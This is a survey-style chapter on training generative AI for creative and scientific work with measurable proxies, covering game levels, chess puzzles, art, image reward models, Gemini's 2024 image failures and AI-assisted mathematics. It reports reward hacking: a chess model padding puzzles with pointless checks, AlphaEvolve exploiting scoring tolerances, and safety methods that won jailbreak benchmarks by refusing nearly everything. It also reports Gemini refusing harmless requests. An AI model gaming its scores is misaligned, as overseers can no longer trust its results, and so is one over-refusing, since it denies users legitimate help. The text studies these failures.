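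## Images, games and engineering design

A game level that nobody can finish is useless, however original, whereas a story that breaks a convention can still be good. A program can test whether a level is playable, but it can't directly test whether the level is fun or a picture is beautiful. Developers who want to train a model for those qualities therefore need a measurable substitute. Some substitutes have worked fairly well, while others have led image models to ignore what the user asked for.

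### Levels that a program can test

Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues (2025), in *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark*, set 12 problems in generating content for games, including mazes, dungeons, bullet patterns and the rules of simple arcade games. Each problem has three separate scores, and each score is the percentage of outputs that pass a test. For a maze, the tests might be:

- quality: the maze takes at least 20 steps to solve
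- controllability: it takes exactly the number of steps the designer asked for
- diversity: its solution differs from those of the other mazes by at least five moves.

An output that passes the quality test is feasible. Keeping the scores apart means that nobody has to decide how much variety makes up for an unsolvable maze. A search algorithm does need a single number, however, and one of the benchmark's formulas considers the three in order. If *q*, *t* and *d* measure how close an output comes to passing the tests for quality, controllability and diversity, its score is

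- *q*/3 if *q* is below 1
- (*q* + *t*)/3 if *q* is 1 but *t* is below 1
- (*q* + *t* + *d*)/3 if *q* and *t* are both 1.

A maze unlike any other scores only 0.3 if its *q* is 0.9. A feasible maze with a *t* of 0.5 scores 0.5, even if it is a near copy of its neighbour. The formula works like a gate, but it gives near misses partial credit so that the search can improve on them.

Khalifa and colleagues tried three simple algorithms, with 360 runs each. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and combines earlier candidates, ended with at least one feasible output in 224 runs. An evolution strategy, which only mutates earlier candidates, did so in 191, and a generator that made new candidates at random and kept the best did so in 32. The random generator's outputs were the most varied on several problems, but nearly all its successes apparently came from the *Arcade Rules* problem, so most of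 that variety was among outputs that didn't work.

No algorithm tested in Khalifa and colleagues' benchmark produced a feasible level for *Super Mario Bros*. To pass the game's quality test, a level must look similar to the original ones, and a search program must be able to finish it. The benchmark enforces similarity, which is a convention, as a hard rule, so a playable level in a new style would fail. This rule may not have caused the failures, since the levels were also very long. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that a high score shows only that a generator suits the hypothetical player described by the benchmark's tests.

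### Laying out an apartment complex

An architect's site plan also has to obey hard rules. In *Generative Design through Quality-Diversity Data Synthesis and Language Models*, Gaier, Stoddart and colleagues (2024) gave those rules to a separate program instead of relying on a language model to follow them. Their system, TileGPT, lays out apartment complexes on a grid of 375 tiles, using building modules based on a prefabricated-housing company's catalogue.

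A small language model turns a request such as "many parks, few units" into a rough plan of buildings and green space. The Wave Function Collapse algorithm then fills in the details. It picks the cell whose contents are least uncertain, chooses a tile for it, and removes from the neighbouring cells every tile that can't go next to that one. It repeats this until the plan is complete or it reaches a contradiction.

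Training the language model required thousands of labelled plans. The researchers made 50,000 with MAP-Elites, which searched for plans that used most of the site and differed in five features: the number of parks, the size of the largest park, the number of housing units, carbon storage and privacy. For comparison, they made another 50,000 by running Wave Function Collapse without search. Every plan in both sets followed the rules, but more than half of the plans made without search fell in the lowest tenth of the range for carbon storage and park size.

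They trained a model on each set and asked both for 100 designs for each of the 243 combinations of low, medium and high values. The model trained on the MAP-Elites plans matched the request more often for nearly every feature, and Wave Function Collapse could complete more of that model's drafts. The other model had trouble with large parks, which were rare in its training data. This is good evidence that a search for variety can produce better training data than random sampling. But the MAP-Elites plans also made better use of the site, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quality.

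TileGPT guarantees valid plans only in a limited sense. Wave Function Collapse takes its rules from a few hand-drawn reference layouts and allows two tiles to touch only in ways those layouts contain. It does not calculate whether a building would stand. It can also turn an incidental pattern in the layouts into a hard rule, forbidding a sound arrangement because nobody drew it.

### Chess puzzles

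A chess puzzle must be a legal position and normally has one winning move. These rules can be checked, but a good puzzle should also surprise the solver, which is a matter of taste. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, tried to put all of this into a reward. They trained a model on puzzles from the chess site Lichess and then used reinforcement learning. An illegal position received −2, a legal one received 0, and a legal one with a unique solution that was also counter-intuitive received 1.

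A position counts as unique if the best move's winning chances exceed the second-best move's by at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. By Lichess's formula, this is about the difference between being three pawns ahead and being level.

The measure of counter-intuitiveness relies on Stockfish, a strong chess program. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, write the score as

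0.8 · (*depth*/50) − 0.1 · (*captured*/9),

where *depth* is how deeply Stockfish must search before it first finds the best move, and *captured* is the value of any piece the move takes (9 for a queen). The score must exceed 0.1. A move that captures nothing passes if Stockfish needs a depth of 7, while a move that takes a queen needs a depth of 13, because people look at captures first.

Feng and colleagues chose the weights using 84 positions they had sorted by hand. On 41 other positions, the score had an average precision of 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for uniqueness alone. Average precision measures how well a score ranks the counter-intuitive positions first. The 0.74 is probably slightly too high, because the researchers also used those 41 positions to choose between versions of the score.

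The model soon earned the reward without making good puzzles. It generated the same position repeatedly, or put extra queens and knights on the board. It also let the losing side give pointless checks, which made Stockfish search deeper but would not surprise a person. The researchers added a KL penalty, a limit on the number of each piece, and a rule that gave a puzzle no extra reward if its position or solution was too close to an earlier one. The share of outputs that were both unique and counter-intuitive then rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% among Lichess's own puzzles.

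Eight strong players rated ten puzzles from each of four sources, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet of AI puzzles picked by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| AI puzzles picked by the reward | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

The paper's claim that its puzzles beat those in books depends on the booklet, which experienced players made by choosing a few puzzles from the 50 highest-scoring positions for each theme. Puzzles that the reward picked without their help scored below the book puzzles on all four ratings. The reward was therefore useful for finding candidates, but people still had to choose the best ones. With only ten puzzles from each source, the booklet's lead for creativity is too small to mean much, though its lead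 for fun is larger.

In *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025), three well-known chess authors then reviewed the booklet. All three admired a puzzle in which White gives up both active rooks so that a badly placed queen can retreat to a corner and attack from there. They rarely agreed on the other puzzles. They objected that some positions were trivial or unrealistic and that the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. Jonathan Levitt, one of the three, thought the endgame compositions were "not yet at a prize-winning level". Levitt and another reviewer, Amatzia Avni, had written books that the researchers used as sources for tuning the reward, so their tastes may have matched the reward unusually closely.

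Selkee and colleagues wanted to let users request puzzles on a theme, such as a sacrifice. The reward for a legal position was 1 plus 20 times its counter-intuitiveness score if the position was unique, on theme and different enough from the others, and zero if it wasn't. Training raised the share of positions that were unique and on theme from 22.4% to 42.3%, but the share that were unique and counter-intuitive fell from 0.41% to 0.23%.

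The size of the rewards probably explains much of this. A puzzle that passes the other tests gets a reward of about 1 if it is plain and 3 if it just reaches the counter-intuitiveness threshold. Surprising puzzles are so rare that a model can get more reward by reliably making plain ones. An earlier run, which did not specify the winning move in advance, had the opposite result: 0.85% of positions were unique and counter-intuitive, but only 16.4% were unique and on theme. Selkee and colleagues wanted control rather than difficulty, so the later run met their goal, although the earlier one would have better suited a player hoping to be surprised.

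### Rewarding art that fits no style

Paintings have no equivalent of a chess engine to measure their originality. *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to reward originality anyway, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a standard GAN, one network, the generator, makes images, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its images as real paintings, but not for departing from existing styles. In *CAN*'s Creative Adversarial Network, the discriminator also learned to sort paintings into 25 styles, from the early Renaissance to pop art, and the generator was trained to make images that looked like art but were hard to sort.

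The generator minimises

log(1 − *D*) − Σ [(1/*K*) log *p*ₖ + (1 − 1/*K*) log(1 − *p*ₖ)],

where *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image is real art, *pₖ* is the probability it gives to style *k*, and *K* is the number of styles. The first term falls as the image looks more like art. The rest is smallest when all the styles seem equally likely. With only two styles, it is 1.39 when the discriminator is undecided and 4.62 when it is 99% sure of one.

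The idea comes from the psychologist Colin Martindale, who argued that artists must keep making their work more stimulating because audiences get used to it, but that audiences reject changes that are too large. The first term is meant to keep the change small.

In one experiment, people recruited online rated images and guessed whether an artist or a computer had made them.

| Images | "Made by an artist" | Novelty (1 to 5) |
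|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionist paintings | 85% | 3.03 |
| Creative Adversarial Network | 75% | 3.27 |
| Ordinary GAN | 65% | 3.08 |
| Paintings from the Art Basel fair, 2016 | 48% | 2.69 |

People took the network's images for human work more often than real paintings from a leading art fair, but the researchers had left out fair paintings with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which would have revealed a human artist. Elgammal and colleagues also accept that passing for human work doesn't prove creativity, since a system that copied paintings perfectly would pass too. The novelty ratings are more relevant, and the network scored only slightly higher on them than the ordinary GAN.

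When the researchers removed the reward for ambiguity, the same network produced recognisable portraits and landscapes. With the reward, its images had no recognisable figures and many looked abstract. An abstract image may be hard to assign to one of 25 styles and still look conventional to someone who visits galleries, so the reward measures only one kind of departure from convention.

### Reward models for beauty

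Developers increasingly train image generators to match popular taste, using reward models like those for text. This suits a user who asks for a dog in a park and wants an attractive picture. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the user explicitly asks for something unattractive.

A language model rewrote 300 ordinary image captions so that each requested two to four qualities that a rating guide treats as bad, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotion. Each image generator made one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. Another model judged which of the two images fitted the rewritten caption better, and its judgements agreed well with people's.

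DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator trained further on a reward for general aesthetics, did worst. In about 64% of cases, the image it made when asked for an unattractive one fitted that request no better than the image it made from the ordinary caption.

The researchers then tested reward models directly by giving them the request for an unattractive image and both images. In a separate test, they edited pictures of happy people to look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as possible, and used prompts that asked for the negative emotion. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the image that matched the request.

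| Model | Unattractive request | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so HPSv3 tended to prefer the wrong image. ImageReward was built from BLIP, which only measures how well an image matches a text. BLIP's high scores suggest that the requests were clear enough and that training on people's preferences caused the failures.

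HPSv3 also gives low scores to a lot of human art. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images typically score between 10 and 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have put them tenth of twelve on HPSv3's own ranking of image sources. In another test, the researchers compared 2,928 photographs that had deliberate flaws, such as blur or grain, to clean AI images of the same content. Even when the prompt asked for the flaw, the clean image scored 5.9 points higher on average.

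HPSv3's data filtering probably contributed. Its developers trained only on pairs of images for which the annotators' agreement gave more than 95% confidence in the winner. This removes careless ratings, but also the pairs on which people's tastes differ, which probably include unusual art.

Some aesthetic rewards may not have this effect. PickScore, another reward model, chose the right image for 85.1% of the unattractive requests, and training a version of Stable Diffusion with it did not significantly reduce how often the generator followed such requests. Flux Krea, whose developers trained it towards their own taste rather than an average, handled these requests better than any other Flux model tested. Google's Nano Banana followed them well and could still make conventionally attractive pictures. Guo and colleagues accept popular taste as a reasonable default but object to models that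 keep to it after the user has asked for something else.

Developers can also use the prompt to discourage ugliness. Zammit, Liapis and Yannakakis (2024), in *MAP-Elites with Transverse Assessment for Multimodal Problems in Creative Domains*, searched for varied cover images for imaginary video games. Their descriptors were complexity and colourfulness, so the archive could hold both plain and garish covers. To improve the pictures, they always told the image generator to avoid "duplication, ugly, text, bad anatomy", which discouraged the deformed monsters a horror game might need.

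### Gemini's pictures of historical people

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot who asked for pictures of German soldiers of the Nazi era received images of racially diverse groups. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that Gemini also added non-white people to pictures of the American Founding Fathers. Gizmodo (2024) described an apparent refusal to draw white people, as well as pictures of Black Vikings. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

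Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, acknowledged in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive". He gave two causes, which are quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tried to make Gemini show a wide range of people, but this "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

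Gemini followed its rule to show people of different ethnicities but failed at the purpose of giving users an accurate picture of the particular people they had asked for. The rule was a sensible default for details that a request leaves open. If someone asks for a group of nurses, for example, always drawing white nurses would be repetitive and misleading. A request for German soldiers in 1943 leaves much less open, but Gemini applied the rule even where the request or the historical record had already settled the details. Its refusals to draw some groups were a separate fault, because they also failed to show a range of people.

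Whether the rule applies has to depend on what the user is asking for, so a list of exempt historical subjects would not fully solve the problem. A novelist illustrating an alternative history, for example, might want a Black Viking, and Gemini should then draw one. An image model can apply the rule when it shouldn't, or fail to apply it when it should.

Google began restoring images of people in August 2024, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). The feature returned with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. Better evaluation sets are a suitable way to fix a rule with the wrong scope, provided they include requests where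 the rule should not apply. The original rule would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of open requests, such as requests for images of nurses.

Google also ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes, according to a company statement quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Restarts Gemini AI's Image Generation Of People*. Google warned that not every image would be perfect. Nano Banana, a later Google model, did well on Guo and colleagues' unusual requests, but their tests did not cover historical accuracy.

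## Scientific and mathematical discovery

No set of test prompts can cover every picture someone might ask an image model to draw. Mathematicians have a stronger check, because a computer can test every step of a proof written in a formal language. This strict checking also makes it practical to consider proposals that look absurd.

Suppose half of a conventional model's algorithms work, but all the working ones are already in textbooks. Suppose also that only 1% of an eccentric model's algorithms work, but all of those are new. Someone who can't test the algorithms should avoid the eccentric model, because 99% of its suggestions fail. Someone with a program that tests each algorithm can generate 1,000 with the eccentric model and find about ten new ones that work, while the conventional model would produce none. Each failure uses only a little computing time.

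### Evolving programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues), put this into practice in 2023. One of its test problems was to choose as many points as possible, with no three in a line, from a grid whose points have eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Lines can wrap around the edges of the grid.

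The language model did not choose the points itself. It wrote short functions that gave every point a priority. A fixed program then went through the points from the highest priority to the lowest and added each one unless it would complete a line. Every set built this way obeys the rule, however odd the function, so the score is simply the number of points. The search repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of several separate populations, called islands, and take two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
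2. Show the language model both functions in order of score and ask for an improved one.
3. Run the new function, discard it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise store it in the same island.
4. From time to time, empty the worst half of the islands and restart each with a good function from a surviving island.

FunSearch evolves programs in separate groups, called islands, to keep one early success from taking over the whole search. It found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496.

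AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in 2025, edits whole programs and can use several scores at once. Its store of programs combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20%.

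The results of these systems are only as reliable as the programs that score them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. The system sometimes earned high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, such as a tolerance for rounding errors, and a looser verifier would have accepted these results as discoveries.

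### A belief about multiplication

Experts can mistake a shared belief for a hard rule. To multiply two *n*-digit numbers, schoolchildren multiply every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about *n*² steps. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, mathematicians thought for millennia that this was the fastest method, until a 23-year-old student found a faster one in 1960.

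Later researchers got the number of steps down to the order of *n* log *n*. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published the algorithm that reached this bound in 2021, and most experts believed that nobody could do better. Nobody had proved it, however. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm from an unreleased model that takes on the order of

*n* · (log *n*)^(1 − ε)

steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². For numbers a trillion bits long, the saving is far too small to measure.

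Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, still considers the improvement enormous. Any fixed power of log *n*, however small, eventually outgrows log log *n*, and a celebrated advance from 2007 saved less than a factor of log log *n*. Others can also increase ε now that they know it can be above zero. Volunteers building on OpenAI's framework had raised it to about 0.003 by the time of *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*, by the pseudonymous 1337isnot1337. Ignoring constant factors, that would save about 1% for trillion-bit numbers.

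Harvey writes that most of OpenAI's other surprising results were "at least supposed to be true", and that this one was not. A judge that scored research proposals by agreement with expert opinion would therefore have rejected it. After two weeks of studying the argument with a language model's help, Harvey found the bound plausible. A proof in Lean, where a computer checks each step, would have greatly raised Harvey's confidence, provided someone had also checked the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

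### The Fourier transform, with a checked proof

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and MRI scanners and mobile phones use it constantly. The standard fast algorithm, published in 1965, takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. OpenAI's October release also contained a very slightly faster method, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that the minimum is about

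*N* · √(log *N*),

up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm.

Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that this result counts gates in a linear circuit, where each gate forms a weighted sum of two existing values. With a million samples, the factor that multiplies *N* would fall from about 20 to about 4.5. Even a perfect program would need at least a fifth to a quarter as many operations as before, ignoring constant factors. Real programs also spend much of their time moving data, which the count excludes, so engineers will keep using the old algorithm.

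The belief that *N* log *N* was necessary had some support. In 1973, Jacques Morgenstern proved it for circuits whose constants are never larger than 1 in absolute value, and later proofs relied on other restrictions. The new algorithm does not obey those restrictions, so it does not contradict the theorems. OpenAI's proof also replaces the old belief with a hard rule that no linear circuit can do substantially better than *N*√(log *N*), so a system can now stop searching for much faster circuits of this kind.

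The November result came with a Lean proof of both the upper and lower bounds. A blogger called Ikesan rebuilt it in about four hours and found no unfinished steps or added assumptions. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, the checker correctly rejected it.

Experts may also have made the opposite mistake. Many were confident that the number of steps for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n*². *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports a claimed proof that would overturn this long-standing conjecture. If the proof is correct, doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 4. A system that trusted the experts would have ignored an existing multiplication algorithm and, if OpenAI is right, searched for an impossible matrix algorithm.

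Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had doubted the confident view about matrices because there was no strong argument either way. But expert opinion was often right. For example, few researchers doubted that a computer with very little memory gains nothing from random choices, and OpenAI's model proved it. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had thought very probable in 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Expert opinion is therefore a reasonable guide to which theorem to try first, but a poor reason to reject a proved theorem.

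### What a proof checker leaves to people

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company gave the model. The model fully solved about 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of all the problems it tried. A system that succeeded this rarely would be close to useless in a field without a good way to detect failures. The average published result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

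Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues regard such corrections as normal for difficult mathematics.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. This is easier when the statement is short, because a person can read it carefully even if nobody can read the whole proof. The formal statement of one October result, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function concerned. Leech and colleagues think that leaves little room for error.

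A proof can also be valid and almost unreadable. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the paper read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". The proof relied on a strange new code and cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. Moshkovitz suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

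If the model had trained only on experts' ratings of how promising a proof looked, this proof would probably have scored badly. The Lean certificate gave people a reason to study it before anyone understood it. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) describes a three-hour lecture that Moshkovitz gave on the proof's structure about a month later. By then, other experts were writing clearer versions.

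Clear exposition is a convention, since a proof can be valid without it, but it lets other people learn the idea and use it elsewhere. OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases. It may be most useful to let the model search without regard for readability, then ask it to rewrite the proofs that pass the checker. A single reward for correctness and readability could discourage a correct but ugly proof before anyone can improve it.

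A surprising theorem can also come from familiar methods. The large step towards the Riemann hypothesis surprised specialists, who had not imagined that anyone could prove such a result without proving the whole hypothesis. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Boden's terms, this is closer to combination than to transformation.

### Requiring a research idea to be surprising

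Systems that run experiments can also have a verifier, though a weaker one than Lean. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8. Each proposed a way to fix a fault in a small language model, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) or power seeking, then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score.

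For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these values, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. This discouraged tricks that worked on only one benchmark. A separate check disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

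Without guidance, the automated researchers kept proposing similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues therefore set a minimum level of novelty for proposals. A language model with web search rated how surprising each proposal was on a scale from 1 to 100, and only proposals rated above 60 went on to training. Ratings of 61 to 80 were for combinations that most researchers would not think to try, or new components made from known parts. An automated researcher could submit any number of proposals, but each rejection used up one of its turns.

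| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the best method, without the gate | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the best method, with the gate | 64 | 66 |
| Benchmark score with the gate | better | about the same |
| Open-ended audit with the gate | worse | much better |

The gate excluded the methods the system would normally have chosen, but it did not lower the score on either problem. It also raised novelty ratings well above those for ideas from experienced human researchers, which averaged 36 and 41. Language models gave the novelty ratings, so some of this increase may come from selecting proposals that such models rate highly.

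The audit used Petri, a tool in which one model holds simulated conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour. Its results reversed the benchmark order. On sycophancy, where the gate had improved the benchmark score, the winning method was only slightly safer than no training, but on power seeking, where the scores had tied, that method was far safer than the one found without the gate.

Chen and colleagues ran only one filtered search for each problem, and results varied a good deal when they repeated other searches. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that a system with a verifier can require surprising methods without much loss in performance, but weak evidence that those methods work better.

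Starting from varied ideas was less effective than filtering for surprise. In a test on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help), Chen and colleagues gave teams of five automated researchers no human idea, one shared idea or five different ideas, with seven runs each. At first, the teams with five ideas spread their proposals over an effective 3.7 families of methods, compared with 2.8 for those with one. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals, and by the second half of the run all the teams were down to about 1.3 families. The extra ideas did not improve the final score. The teams apparently converged because each researcher could see which methods scored well and copy them.

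### How often ideas are both new and useful

In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 attempts each to improve a program that trains a small language model. If a change improved the result, the system kept it and the model built on it. Zhao and colleagues counted a change as new in a weaker sense if the model had not already set the same variables to the same values, and in a stronger sense if it had not already tried changing that set of variables at all.

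| Model | Kept | New values | New set of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 96% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 24% | 96% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 84% | 31% |
| GLM-5.2 | 23% | 90% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 96% | 48% |

Nearly every change was new in the weaker sense, since even changing a setting from 0.1 to 0.11 counts. The models differed much more in how often they tried something new in the stronger sense. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of kept changes and the lowest share of new directions. It repeatedly adjusted the same variables, once for 13 attempts in a row.

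Zhao and colleagues report the two shares separately, but their other figures allow an estimate of the overlap. Changes to a new set of variables made up 37% of attempts and 62.8% of the total improvement. Those the system kept improved the result by 0.00136 on average, about three times the 0.00045 from kept changes that only gave new values to a set already tried. These figures imply that roughly 50 of the 600 attempts, or 8–9%, were both kept and new in the stronger sense. They also imply that the system kept both kinds of change about equally often, in a little under a quarter of attempts.

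Part of that advantage probably comes from timing, because at the start of a run every set of variables is new and the easiest improvements are still available. Models that explored more sets did tend to finish with better results (a correlation of 0.79), but with only six models this was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). The models with the most kept changes tended, if anything, to improve less. A developer who trained a model to maximise its share of successes would be rewarding caution, and might get a long series of tiny adjustments.

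The study's measure of historical novelty is less useful. It counts an idea as new unless the model's reasoning attributes it to a particular source, and 85–94% of ideas passed. An idea reused from a published paper would also pass if the model didn't mention the paper.

### Four thousand ideas, 200 of them distinct

An idea can also seem original because its reader has not seen the system's other ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review human and model ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

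To find good ideas, the system generated 4,000 on each topic. Only about 200 were distinct, and the share of new ideas kept falling as the system produced more. The reviewers saw a small selection with the duplicates removed, so they could not detect the repetition.

The number of distinct ideas depends on the test for duplicates, which counted two ideas as the same if their embedding similarity was above 0.8. As the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind showed, answers on one topic can exceed such a threshold even when their ideas differ. New ideas are also more likely to be marked as duplicates as the list grows, because each has to differ from every earlier one. So the true number was probably higher than 200, though not close to 4,000.

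In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested the ideas in practice. Each of 43 researchers carried out a randomly assigned idea, spending more than 100 hours on it, and wrote a short paper. Reviewers again did not know where the ideas had come from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the model's original advantage disappeared. The study used older models, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems. Still, the result shows that even experts' judgements of untested proposals can be very unreliable.

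### Solutions that already existed

Checking that a result is new can be harder than checking that it is correct. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, objected. His website marked a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

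Google DeepMind found a similar pattern when it applied a Gemini-based system to 700 problems that the website listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) reports results on 13 of them. Five solutions appeared to be new, and for the other eight the system found existing solutions in the literature.

A proof checker would have accepted the old and new solutions alike, because it tests validity and has no record of published work. Weil and Bloom were in effect judging novelty against different reference sets. The solutions were new to Bloom's website but already in the mathematical literature. Finding a forgotten paper is useful because it saves other people from repeating the work, but it is a different achievement from solving the problem.

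The risk of mistaking an existing solution for a new one is greatest for obscure questions that few people have tried to answer, so the search for earlier solutions should be more thorough when a system solves one. The risk is small for a problem as famous as the Unique Games Conjecture, because a published proof would have been hard to overlook. A model may also reproduce a proof from its training data without citing it, so a lack of references in its answer is not evidence of originality.

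### Fields without a quick verifier

Most scientific questions have no equivalent of Lean. A chemist can check a molecule's bonds in milliseconds, but it takes years of trials to learn whether the molecule is a good drug. Even in computing, one of the faster fields, testing each of Si and colleagues' ideas took more than 100 hours. At that rate, it is impractical to run 1,000 failed tests for ten successes, so ideas have to be screened before they are tested.

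Quick proxy measures tend to fail when a system optimises them hard. Chen and colleagues gave one team of automated researchers a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other. The method was new and passed its test, but the test measured too little of the fault.

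A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave the same result. Each of three teams improved the score on its own benchmark but made almost no average gain on benchmarks it had not seen. Some methods scored especially well by making the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The researchers caught these with a separate limit on refusals, which worked as a hard rule. Several different tests are harder to exploit than one, and a final test not used in the search can show whether the gains are real.

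There may also be little point in optimising a substitute to the limit. Chen and colleagues audited models produced by methods from different places in the ranking for deception. The audit score, where lower is safer, was 8.1 for a method near the bottom, 5.4 for one in the middle and 5.7 for the top-ranked method. They tested only four methods, so the levelling-off is uncertain. If it is real, researchers would do better to pick several dissimilar methods from the upper half of the ranking and spend their remaining effort on slower, more realistic tests.

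Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that researchers can reserve expensive ones for the most promising ideas. This would save time, but it could also let prior expectations guide the search again, when a verifier makes them unnecessary. A forecaster trained on everything published up to 2025 would probably have given almost no chance to multiplying integers in fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Researchers could reduce this risk by using forecasts to decide the order of experiments, and by setting aside part of the budget for ideas that have low predicted odds but differ from anything already tried.
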